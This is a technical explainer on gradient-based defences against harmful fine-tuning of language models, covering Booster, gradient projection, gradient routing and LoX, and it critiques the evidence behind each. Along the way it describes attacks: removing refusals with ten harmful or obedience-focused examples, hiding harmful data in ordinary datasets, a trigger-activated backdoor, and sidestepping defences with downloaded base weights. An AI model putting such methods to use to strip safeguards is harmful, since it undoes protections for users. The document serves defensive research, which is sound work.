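# Gradient-based defences against harmful fine-tuning: Booster, gradient projection and gradient routing

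## Harmful fine-tuning and the points at which a defender can act

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Harmful fine-tuning removes those refusals by training the model further on data that is wholly or partly harmful. It takes little data and can happen by accident. One family of defences works on the gradient, which a training algorithm uses to compute each change to the model. These defences weaken the gradients that cause the loss of refusals, remove part of them, or confine their effect to chosen parts of the model.

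### Loss, gradient and step

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for each token of a target answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The harmful loss is the average loss over harmful answers to harmful requests, and it falls as the model learns to comply.

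The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. An optimiser, the algorithm that runs the training, computes the gradient $g$ on a small batch of examples and moves the weights $w$ a short way against it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. AdamW, the usual optimiser in this research, also rescales each entry of the gradient using a running record of earlier gradients, so its steps are not exactly parallel to $g$. The harmful gradient is the gradient of the harmful loss, and a step in the opposite direction makes harmful answers more likely.

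Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model, using a smaller and more specific dataset. Much fine-tuning uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 LoRA for that matrix trains two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many.

Refusal training is also fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that human raters prefer. The gradient of the loss on trusted safety examples like these is called the alignment gradient. Later training can change the same weights, so the refusal behaviour may not last.

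Many of the defences compare gradients as arrows. For a model with two weights, these arrows can be drawn on a map, with one weight on the east–west axis and the other on the north–south axis. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0), due east, and the gradient from a user's batch of data is (3, 4), roughly north-east. Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, 1×3 + 0×4 = 3, so a training step on the user's batch with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the harmful loss by about $3\eta$. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two arrows, 1 and 5, gives their cosine similarity, 0.6, which compares only direction and ranges from −1 to 1. If the user's gradient were (0, 4), the arrows would be orthogonal (at right angles) and their dot product would be zero, so a short training step would leave the harmful loss almost unchanged. Gradient projection therefore subtracts the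 eastward part, (3, 0), from the user's original gradient and trains on what remains. These estimates hold only for short steps, because the harmful gradient changes direction as the weights change.

A subspace is the set of all arrows that can be made by stretching and adding a few chosen arrows. On a map, the east–west line is a one-dimensional subspace, and blocking it leaves only north–south travel. In a model with 7 billion weights, blocking a hundred directions leaves nearly 7 billion. The central dispute about these methods is whether an optimiser can restore harmful behaviour through the remaining directions.

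### How little harmful data it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no explicitly toxic content, written to make obedience the model's first priority, had much the same effect. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less.

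The harmful examples may be a small part of an otherwise ordinary dataset. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples drawn mostly from SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. With no harmful examples in the mix, 1.3% of the model's answers to harmful test requests were harmful. This rose to 21.9% with 50 harmful examples, 33.7% with 100 and 61.7% with 200. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed between 91% and 93% across the three mixtures with harmful examples, so a customer who checked only their own task would notice nothing wrong. More training also raised the rate of harmful answers when the share of harmful data was held at 10%, from 13.6% with 500 examples in total to 75.3% with 2,500.

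In the same experiments, training on purely harmful data lowered the harmful loss, even on harmful examples the model had never seen, while training on SST-2 alone raised it slightly. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that the loss on the original refusal examples rises as the harmful share of the data grows. These results suggest that the model learns harmful answers and forgets its refusals at the same time, and a defence can try to slow either process.

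### Who controls the training

In a fine-tuning service, users upload data and the provider runs the training. Huang and colleagues set out the usual assumptions in their survey. The user controls only the data. The provider can filter that data, change the training algorithm and its settings, and inspect the model before deployment. It also has harmful examples that differ from the ones an attacker uploads. Harmful data may come from a saboteur who wants to embarrass the provider or expose it to legal action, but Huang and colleagues consider careless users who never checked their data more common. Real services have sometimes given users slightly more control. For example, Qi and colleagues could also set the number of epochs, or passes through the data, when fine-tuning through OpenAI.

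Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't control how others fine-tune them. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe an asymmetry in which the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then chooses the data, objective, optimiser and length of training with access to the defended weights. A defence that consists of a rule about how to run training doesn't work here, because the attacker can ignore it.

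Some products fall in between, such as Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines. According to VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here*, Tinker's users control the loss function and the training loop while the company runs the hardware. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* contrasts this with services that don't give users control of the training loop. A company offering a service like Tinker could still test the finished model, but it could enforce gradient projection only by building it into the functions that users call. A model can also be in both settings at once. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights of the company's model Inkling were available for download on the day it opened for fine-tuning on Tinker. Anyone who runs into a safeguard on Tinker can download the weights and train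 elsewhere.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues attacked. Its *Deprecations* page lists 7 May 2026 as the end of access for new organisations and 6 January 2027 as the date from which even active customers will be unable to start fine-tuning jobs.

### Before, during and after

A defence can act before the user's training, during it or after it. Acting before has an economic attraction, which Huang and colleagues give as their reason for designing Booster that way: the provider pays once, and the same hardened model serves every later request. The drawback is that the defender has to guess what the harmful data will look like. (The survey also counts a still earlier option, filtering harmful text out of the corpus on which the model first trains.)

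During training, the provider can use the user's actual gradients, but this adds computation to every job. Afterwards, it can repair the model or decline to deploy it. Safe LoRA, one of the repair methods in the survey, projects the finished weight change onto a subspace computed from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model. According to the survey, repeating the refusal training after each job takes too much computation per request and may damage the skill the user paid for.

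Providers also run checks that don't modify the gradients. As of early 2025, Microsoft's documentation describes an automatic scan of the uploaded data and a test of the finished model before deployment. The job stops if the scan finds harmful content above a set severity. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), however, assembled eight attacks that basic content moderation of the dataset could not detect, and proposed an auditing agent that examines the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

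Only the first of the three moments exists for a developer who publishes the weights.

### Harmful score and fine-tune accuracy

Most of the experiments report two numbers. One is the harmful score, the percentage of answers to harmful test requests that a classifier marks as harmful, so lower is safer. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) computes it as Huang and colleagues do, by giving the fine-tuned model 1,000 unseen requests and running a moderation model over the answers. Both the requests and the moderation model come from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers.

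Fine-tune accuracy is accuracy on the user's legitimate task after fine-tuning. For example, it can be the share of correct labels on 872 SST-2 test sentences, or of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The term is used more loosely for open-ended tasks such as AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where it means the rate at which a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. A defence has to do well on both fine-tune accuracy and harmful score, since a model that produced only gibberish would have a low harmful score.

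A classifier judges the 1,000 answers without human review, so its errors affect the harmful score. The survey tested the BeaverTails moderation model as a filter for training data and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Those rates cannot apply exactly to the harmful score, because the undefended Llama2-7B scored only 1.3 after clean fine-tuning, which is below the false-alarm rate. The classifier must wrongly flag plain refusals less often than harmless data in general. Sampling also adds noise. With 1,000 requests, chance can move a score of 10 by nearly two points in either direction. Small gaps between defences are therefore weak evidence that one is better, though many of the reported gaps are tens of points.

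A more serious worry is that the defender's harmful examples, the attacker's harmful examples, the test requests and the classifier in the Booster experiments all come from BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues keep the defender's examples separate from the attacker's but draw both from the same distribution, so their results describe a defender who has guessed well what kind of harmful data the attacker will use.

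Scores from different papers are hard to compare, so a defended model's score is informative only beside the undefended score from the same experiment. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 330 harmful instructions on a scale from 1 to 5, while other groups search the answers for stock refusal phrases. Scores can differ widely even when the metric, task and percentage of harmful data are the same. With 5% harmful data, the undefended model scored 67.9 in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, who used the newer Llama3.1-8B, and 21.9 in the Booster paper, which used Llama2-7B.

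### Five ways of acting on a gradient

Booster is the standard example of attenuation, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) adds a term of the same kind to its safety training. SafeGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), uses projection. *Antibody* (2026) combines attenuation before the user's training with screening during it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) use masking in *Gradient Routing*. SaLoRA, which the survey describes, adds to the network a fixed module that projects the output of the LoRA addition into an orthogonal subspace. Gradients travel backwards through the same module, so the part it blocks never reaches the weights during training.

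| Action | What it does | Example | When | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuate | Trains the model in advance so that a harmful step lowers the harmful loss by less | Booster | Before | Fine-tuning service, open weights |
| Project | Subtracts the gradient's component along a chosen direction or subspace | SafeGrad | During | Fine-tuning service |
| Screen | Gives suspect examples less weight in the batch gradient, or none | Antibody, second stage | During | Fine-tuning service |
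| Mask | Lets labelled data change only chosen weights | Gradient routing | Before, in the developer's own training | Fine-tuning service, open weights |
| Block inside a layer | Adds a fixed module that stops part of the gradient | SaLoRA | During | Fine-tuning service |

The last column depends on what the defender hands over. The effects of attenuation and masking are in the weights, so they remain when the model is shared. The other three depend on a training procedure or an added module that anyone holding the weights can leave out, which is why Zloczower and colleagues exclude Antibody's second stage from their open-weights analysis. "Can work" means only that the defence is still present when the attack begins.

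### "Gradient Route" and "gradient projection"

Lu and colleagues group "Booster and Gradient Route" as defences against specific directions of malicious gradients, and cite Cloud and colleagues for the second. Cloud and colleagues call their method gradient routing, and use "gradient route" for the set of multipliers that the trainer assigns to a single data point, one for each connection in the network's computation. A multiplier of 1 lets the gradient through that connection and 0 stops it.

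The description fits gradient routing less well than the name does. Gradient routing does not estimate a malicious direction, because the data labels determine its masks. Cloud and colleagues used it to train models from scratch, so that a developer could later delete the part of the network that had learned the unwanted material. Lu and colleagues include Booster in their comparison of defences but leave out gradient routing, so their comparison provides no evidence about how well routing performs.

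Neither method is a projection in the strict sense. Projecting a gradient $g$ away from a direction $h$ means replacing it with

$$g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\, h$$

which is the subtraction of (3, 0) from (3, 4) on the map. Booster never touches the user's gradient; it changes the weights from which the user starts. Gradient routing comes closer, since setting some entries of a gradient to zero is, geometrically, a projection onto the remaining axes. But the data's label picks those axes, the multipliers can take values other than 0 and 1, and in practice the masks sit on the outputs of a few layers, so they also alter the gradients of the layers before them. Safe LoRA does project, but it projects a finished weight change, when there are no gradients left to alter. "Gradient projection" properly covers SafeGrad and the other methods that subtract a component from the gradient while training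 runs, and "gradient-based defences" is the safer name for the whole group.

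## Estimating the direction to block

The projection formula assumes that the direction $h$ is known, but in practice a defender has to estimate it from example data or from the weights of existing models. If the estimate is poor, the projection removes the wrong part of the user's gradient. Several groups have found that refusal behaviour depends on surprisingly few directions, which suggests that estimating them may be easy, but the evidence that those directions are specific to safety is much weaker.

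### Three sources for a direction

The most direct estimate is the harmful gradient. The defender must collect harmful requests with harmful answers, compute the gradient of the loss on each, and average them. Booster relies on a gradient of this kind. The average reflects only the kinds of harm in the collection, so a gradient averaged over toxic answers may be quite different from the gradient on Qi and colleagues' obedience examples. The opening words of each answer may also dominate the average, because the loss produces its largest gradients on improbable words, and a model that refuses gives a very low probability to an opening such as "Sure, here is". The estimate may then capture the switch from refusing to complying, but little of the harmful content that follows.

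Computing the alignment gradient requires harmful requests and refusals but no harmful answers, so any developer who has done refusal training already has the data. SafeGrad uses a variant whose loss compares whole probability distributions over the next token, which provides more information per example than a single target word. An estimate based on refusals can miss attacks that leave ordinary refusals intact. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The model then answered 92.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 12.4% without it. Because most ordinary refusals survive, gradients from such data need not strongly oppose the gradient on those refusals. A model that already refuses reliably also has almost no loss left on refusals, so the alignment gradient is small and the wording of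 the stored refusals may determine much of its direction.

A defender with no example data can estimate the direction from model weights. Subtracting the weights of a base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the aligned model built on it gives the total change from alignment. Safe LoRA takes its subspace from this difference. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes Safe LoRA as needing no training or data, and mentions AsFT, which applies a safety direction at every training step. The weight difference also includes changes unrelated to safety, such as general instruction-following. The defender needs the base model too, and its developer may never have released it. If the developer has released it, an attacker can download it and start from it instead of the aligned model.

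### Directions in a weight matrix

Each weight matrix has a gradient that is itself a matrix of the same shape, and so is the difference between two versions of the weights. The standard way to find the main directions in such a matrix $M$ is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple patterns:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, each $v_i$ is a direction in its input, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of the pattern. The decomposition orders the patterns from strongest to weakest. Their squared strengths add up to the squared length of the whole matrix, often called its energy, so the top $k$ patterns hold this share of it:

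$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$$

A matrix is approximately low-rank if a small $k$ gives a share close to 1. The defender can then use the span of the top few $u_i$ as the protected subspace and remove the part of a user's gradient that lies in it.

### How many directions a safety gradient occupies

*Safety at One Shot* applies this decomposition to the gradient on a refusal in four chat models. The table gives the share of the gradient's energy in the top directions.

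| Top directions | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The main matrices in Llama-2-7B are at least 4,096 wide, so 20 directions are about 0.5% of the possible ones. The paper gives no comparison to show whether this concentration is unusual. It describes the shares for safety gradients as the highest, but its table has no row for any other gradient. Some concentration is guaranteed because the gradient of a weight matrix for a single training text is a sum of one rank-one pattern per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Any short text will therefore give a low-rank gradient, whether it is a refusal or a recipe. This limit can't fully explain the concentration, because in Llama-2-7B the share still rises from 95% to 99% between 100 and 1,000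 directions, which would be impossible for a text of a few dozen tokens. A benign gradient from texts of the same length would have shown how much of the effect is specific to safety.

Zhang, He and colleagues tested the claim that different refusals push the model in nearly the same direction. They compared the gradient of one general refusal with the average gradient over 256 refused requests from 11 categories of harm, and scored the overlap between the two sets of directions from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (one set contains the other). The best of three general refusals scored 0.85 in Llama-2-7B and 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B. The weakest scored 0.75 in Llama-2-7B.

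An overlap of 0.85 is more impressive when fewer directions are compared. Out of 4,096 directions, two unrelated subspaces overlap by about 0.005 on average if they have 20 directions each, and by about 0.5 if they have 2,048 each. *Safety at One Shot* reports neither the number of directions nor the overlap expected by chance. Llama-2-7B also wrote all 256 refusals, so they are probably similar in style, and similar wording alone would make the gradients more alike.

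The behavioural results are stronger. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, and it then complied with 95.5% of harmful test requests. After they trained it for ten passes on a single refusal, to a question about bypassing security checks, compliance fell to 0%. Compliance fell from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, both slightly below their rates before the harmful fine-tuning. When the harmful examples were mixed with GSM8K maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B kept its 84.7% accuracy on GSM8K after the repair. The repair worked about as well when the models had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100.

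The choice of refusal mattered. Harmful fine-tuning left Llama-2-7B with a compliance rate of 95.2%, which three general refusals reduced to between 0% and 0.3%. The rate was still 16.4% with a refusal to write malware and 15.2% with a refusal to give tailored financial advice. A defender who estimates the safety direction from one narrow category should therefore expect gaps in protection.

Zhang, He and colleagues also skipped the training and added only the strongest patterns of the refusal gradient to the corrupted weights. The number of patterns needed for full recovery is given as 20 in the main text and 50 in the appendix. Too small a correction left the model compliant, while one above about 1.2 times the standard amount made it refuse harmless requests, so the direction evidently encodes a general tendency to refuse as well as the ability to recognise harm.

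These repairs show that moving the weights along a few directions is enough to restore refusals. A projection defence works only if those directions are also necessary for the damage, so that fine-tuning can't remove refusals without using them. The repairs don't show this, because fine-tuning might also be able to remove refusals along other directions.

### The comparison with useful gradients

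The missing comparison appears in a later paper, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while gradients for useful tasks spread over a much broader one. The two subspaces are often negatively correlated, they find, so a step towards the user's task tends to undo some safety. They also find that a single example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. Based on these findings, their projection method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the part of the user's gradient that conflicts with safety.

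If safety gradients are narrow and useful gradients broad, a defender can block the narrow subspace and leave most of the user's training alone. But SPF does not independently confirm *Safety at One Shot*, because SPF's ten authors include all seven from the earlier paper. Refusals are also unusually uniform, while answers to maths or coding problems vary a great deal. A fairer comparison would use a benign dataset whose answers are as repetitive as refusals, such as one that trains a customer-service model to redirect every question to a help page. If its gradients were equally low-rank, low rank would be a property of repetitive answers in general.

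### LoX and the weight difference

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the safety subspace in the weights. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on up to 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. They then decomposed the difference between the aligned and base weights, kept only the top few directions in each matrix, and added these to the base model. Six directions per matrix were enough for the model to resist all the harmful test requests. Three were enough for a Llama model aligned on less data and for two versions of Mistral-7B. The test was fairly lenient. It used 100 requests and counted as harmful only the answers that a GPT judge gave the worst possible mark.

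The weight difference as a whole was far from low-rank. In the model with the most alignment data, the top ten directions held 39% of the difference's norm, or about 15% of its squared norm, and 2,000 directions were needed to reach 96% of the norm. So a few directions accounted for the refusals, but most of the change that alignment made to the weights was in other directions.

Perin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting these top directions. As evidence, they measured the top ten directions' share of the total change from the base model, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The share fell from 0.431 to 0.170 in the model with the least alignment data, and from 0.387 to 0.218 in the model with the most. The model with the larger drop also complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning (53% against 15%), although the paper elsewhere gives 47% and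 33% for that model.

A falling share is weak evidence of counteraction, however, because the measure divides by the total change, which fine-tuning makes larger wherever it moves the weights. If fine-tuning added a change one and a half times as long as the alignment update, at right angles to it and wholly outside the safety subspace, the weights would not move along any safety direction. But the share would drop from 0.387 to about 0.21, almost the fall that Perin and colleagues observed.

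Their defence gives a better test, because it intervenes on the directions. LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens the top $k$ directions before anyone fine-tunes the model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, P_k D$$

Here $W$ is the aligned weights, $D$ is their difference from the base weights, and $P_k$ keeps the part of $D$ in the top $k$ directions. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1.25$, which made those directions 2.25 times as strong as alignment had made them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model with the most alignment data complied with 9% of harmful requests instead of 63%. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, it complied with 7% instead of 52%. Strengthening all the directions worked less well than strengthening a few, which supports the view that the top ones matter most for refusal.

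Against the obedience attack of Qi and colleagues, LoX cut the average compliance rate from 84.3% to 42.3%, but results varied widely across the three runs, at 12%, 38% and 77%. With less alignment data, LoX raised the attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. It also lowered the model's helpfulness score before any fine-tuning, from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5, and pushing the directions further produced broken sentences. This suggests that the directions encode more than safety, because a direction that encoded only safety shouldn't affect how well a model answers ordinary questions.

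Perin and colleagues point out that anyone who can compute the LoX direction must already have an unaligned model, so they argue that attackers gain nothing from the method. Needing an unaligned model also means that LoX protects a published model only while the developer keeps the base version private.

### Four tests of a separate safety subspace

The clearest version of the claim that safety has its own directions is in *LSSF*, a method for repairing fine-tuned models. It describes a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested such claims on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They took the main directions of the aligned-minus-base difference as the candidate subspace. Their controls were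 random directions from the same decomposition and the top directions of a random matrix.

Ponkshe and colleagues first kept only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay inside the candidate subspace. One set of updates came from 20,000 maths problems and another from 4,000 harmful examples. The same share of both fell inside the subspace, although a subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update. Random directions captured just as much. Keeping the top directions preserved more of the gain in maths and more of the harmfulness than keeping random directions with the same energy, so they interpret the top directions as ones to which the model is sensitive in general.

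The figures for Llama 2 7B are slightly less symmetrical than that summary suggests. A GPT judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and harmful fine-tuning had raised the score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping the top half of the directions left the score at 2.61, preserving about half of the rise, while the two random controls left it at 2.09 and 2.15, preserving about a quarter or less. Fine-tuning on maths had raised accuracy from 20% to 30%, and the top half preserved six of those ten points, against five for the controls. In this model, the top directions seem to have mattered more for harm than for maths. The accuracies are given to only two digits, without error bars, so the difference is weak evidence, but the top directions may partly favour harm.

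In the experiment closest to an actual defence, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the top alignment directions from the finished update. Utility fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the alignment directions worked less well here than choosing directions at random.

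They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. All pairs overlapped by more than chance. The alignment and harmful updates did not have the strongest overlap in any layer of any of the five models, although they should have if there were a shared safety subspace. The maths and harmful updates overlapped more. This may be partly because both of those updates start from the same aligned weights and use the same training settings, while the alignment update starts from the base model.

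In a final experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues studied activations instead of weights. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes a prompt. They compared activations for maths problems with those for two unrelated sets of harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems. This seems to conflict with earlier work in which researchers switched refusal on and off by editing a single activation direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that result, but they regard the direction as a local way to control one fixed model, which may not survive fine-tuning or be specific to safety.

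Several checks support their reading. General knowledge scores stayed level across the projections in the two Qwen models they tested, so harmfulness did not drop simply because the models were broken and producing nonsense. Refusals of harmless prompts also stayed rare. They repeated the weight experiments on a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a different kind of safety training and found the same pattern. Their attempt to isolate safety more cleanly is less convincing. They trained base models on safe answers alone, without the rest of the alignment process, but the resulting Llama 2 7B hardly learned to be safe, so directions taken from it can't show much about where safety lies. It scored 3.54 for harmfulness, against 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version.

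### Whether the findings conflict

Distinguishing low rank from exclusivity resolves most of the disagreement. A low-rank safety gradient occupies few directions, but other gradients can use those directions too. In the two-weight example, the harmful gradient (1, 0) occupies a single direction, the lowest possible rank. The user's gradient (3, 4) has 36% of its energy in that direction, and projection removes all of that energy. LoX found that a few directions carry refusal, and its helpfulness scores suggest that they also carry other things, as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect.

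The papers also measure different things. *Safety at One Shot* and SPF describe gradients, each computed at one set of weights, while LoX and Ponkshe and colleagues describe the total change in weights over training. Perin and colleagues' largest alignment run took about 1,500 steps, each with a gradient computed at new weights. Even if each gradient had only 20 directions, their sum could fill most of the space if those directions turned gradually during training. AdamW adds to the spread, because it rescales every entry of the gradient separately and can turn a low-rank gradient into a step of much higher rank. Ten directions hold 75% of the energy of a refusal gradient in Llama-2-7B and about 15% of the energy of a weight difference, so these two results are compatible.

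For the same reason, the removal experiment counts more heavily against Safe LoRA, which edits a finished update, than against methods that project during training. Removing directions from a finished update leaves no chance to recover the lost accuracy. With projection at each step, the optimiser can keep reducing the user's loss through the remaining directions, so the damage to accuracy could be smaller. But it can also use those directions to fit the harmful data. Ponkshe and colleagues also removed movement both ways along each direction, while a method like SPF removes only the part that conflicts with safety. This difference could matter a lot if the user's task needs movement one way and the harmful data pushes the other way.

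When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the top 1% of directions of the harmful update in Llama 2 7B, roughly 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide, harmfulness was 1.81, barely above the untouched model's 1.74. In LoX's version of the same architecture, six directions were enough to install refusals. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to act mostly outside the directions through which alignment produced the refusals. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different alignment training. The next fraction in Ponkshe and colleagues' tables is 25%, over 1,000 directions, and nobody has reported the removal test for subspaces of one or two hundred directions, about the size a defender might choose.

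*LSSF*'s claim of isolation from general capabilities conflicts with these results, and the five-model study has the better controls. The low-rank evidence is good reason to expect that a small set of refusals will yield a usable direction, but it doesn't show that blocking that direction will preserve performance on the user's task or stop the harm.

### Checking an estimated direction

A defender can check a direction before relying on it. The easiest check is to split the safety examples in half, estimate the subspace from each half and measure the overlap. Two random subspaces of $k$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an expected overlap of $k/d$, so the score should be far above that. The defender should also compare subspaces estimated from different categories, such as refusals about malware and refusals about fraud. Comparing the subspace with one estimated from short, repetitive,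 harmless answers will show whether the method has found refusal or only repetition.

The defender should next measure how much of the user's gradient lies in the subspace when the data is clean. A random subspace of 20 directions out of 4,096 would hold about 0.5% of the gradient's energy on average. If the estimated subspace holds 10%, blocking it will impair fine-tuning for every honest customer. The defender should repeat this measurement partway through fine-tuning and re-estimate the subspace from the current weights, because a direction that was accurate at the first step may be inaccurate by the five-hundredth.

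Only a controlled run can show whether blocking the subspace works. The defender fine-tunes the model on the same contaminated dataset in separate runs with no defence, with the estimated subspace blocked, and with random subspaces of equal size blocked. Following Ponkshe and colleagues, the random subspaces should include some drawn from the same decomposition and some from a random matrix. The estimate is useful if blocking it lowers the harmful score more than blocking the random subspaces does, at the same fine-tune accuracy. A lower harmful score alone is weak evidence, because blocking anything the model is sensitive to slows all learning, including harmful learning.

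A random subspace of equal size isn't quite a fair comparison either. Blocking an estimated subspace that holds 10% of the gradient's energy shortens each step more than blocking a random one that holds 0.5%, and shorter steps do less damage whatever their direction. A further control should therefore block a random subspace large enough to remove the same energy, which in this example means about 410 directions. The defender should also test the finished model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, since the repairs in *Safety at One Shot* caused over-refusal when the correction was too strong. Each condition also needs several runs, because the first of the three obedience attacks on LoX gave 12% and a later one gave 77%.

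## Booster: weakening the harmful gradient before users fine-tune

Booster uses an estimate of the harmful gradient during refusal training to adjust the model's weights, so that harmful examples will produce a weaker gradient when a user later fine-tunes the model. This is an alternative to blocking the harmful gradient during fine-tuning.

### From a measurement to a penalty

Booster is based on the finding that training on harmful data lowers the harmful loss, while training on SST-2 alone raises it slightly. The harmful score rose with the number of steps on harmful data but barely changed with steps on SST-2. Huang and colleagues concluded that training steps on harmful data, which they call harmful perturbations, break alignment, and that a model would be safer if each of those steps lowered the harmful loss by less.

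SST-2 is an easy test because its answers are one-word labels. The harmless instruction datasets that Qi and colleagues used to weaken refusals would be a harder one. Booster might help there too, because a smaller harmful gradient limits how much any short step can lower the harmful loss. But the clean-data experiment used only SST-2, where the undefended model already scored 1.3 and the Booster model scored 1.9.

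Booster trains the model to minimise

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the loss on refusals and $h$ is the harmful loss (in the projection formula, $h$ stood for a direction). Dividing the harmful gradient by its length ensures that the simulated harmful step always has length $\alpha$. The bracketed term is how much that step would lower the harmful loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the refusal loss.

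Booster penalises the difference between the harmful loss before and after the simulated step, so raising both by the same amount does not improve the objective. A more obvious design would maximise the harmful loss after the step, which is roughly what TAR, a defence published about a month before Booster, does. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar term, the harmful loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word in reply to every prompt. This can happen because the harmful loss has no upper limit, so the optimiser can always improve such an objective by raising the loss further.

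### Three gradient passes

Each step of refusal training now needs three gradients:

1. the gradient of the refusal loss on a batch of refusals, $\nabla f(w)$
2. the harmful gradient on a batch of harmful answers, $\nabla h(w)$
3. the harmful gradient on the same harmful batch at the temporary weights $w' = w - \alpha \nabla h(w)/\|\nabla h(w)\|$

The optimiser then returns to the original weights and updates them:

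$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla f(w_t) + \lambda\left[\nabla h(w_t) - \nabla h(w'_t)\right]\right)$$

When the simulated step is short, Booster approximately penalises the length of the harmful gradient, because moving a distance $\alpha$ straight down a slope of steepness $\|\nabla h\|$ lowers the harmful loss by about $\alpha\|\nabla h\|$. Huang and colleagues note that this resembles a gradient-length penalty that Zhao, Zhang and Hu used in 2022 to help models generalise.

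The update formula isn't the exact gradient of the penalty. The simulated step depends on the weights, because the harmful gradient points in a different direction at different weights, and an exact calculation would have to follow that change. This requires second derivatives, which are expensive in a large model, so Booster ignores them. With $\hat g$ for the harmful gradient scaled to length 1, the omitted term is

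$$\alpha \left(\frac{\partial \hat g}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla h(w')$$

This omission introduces little error when $\alpha$ is small. Because $\hat g$ has fixed length, any small change in it is at right angles to it. The harmful gradient at $w'$ is still nearly parallel to $\hat g$, so its product with that change is zero apart from a remainder proportional to $\alpha$. The factor $\alpha$ in front makes the whole omitted term proportional to $\alpha^2$. The part that Booster keeps is proportional to $\alpha$, so halving the simulated step halves that part and quarters the error. The approximation gets worse as the harmful gradient shrinks, because a small change to a very short vector can change its direction a lot.

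### An example with one weight

Suppose the model has a single weight $w$ and the harmful loss is $h = 2w^2$. At $w = 1$, the harmful loss is 2 and its gradient, $4w$, is 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the simulated step moves the weight to 0.9 and lowers the harmful loss to 1.62. The penalty is the difference, 0.38, which is close to the estimate $\alpha\|\nabla h\| = 0.4$.

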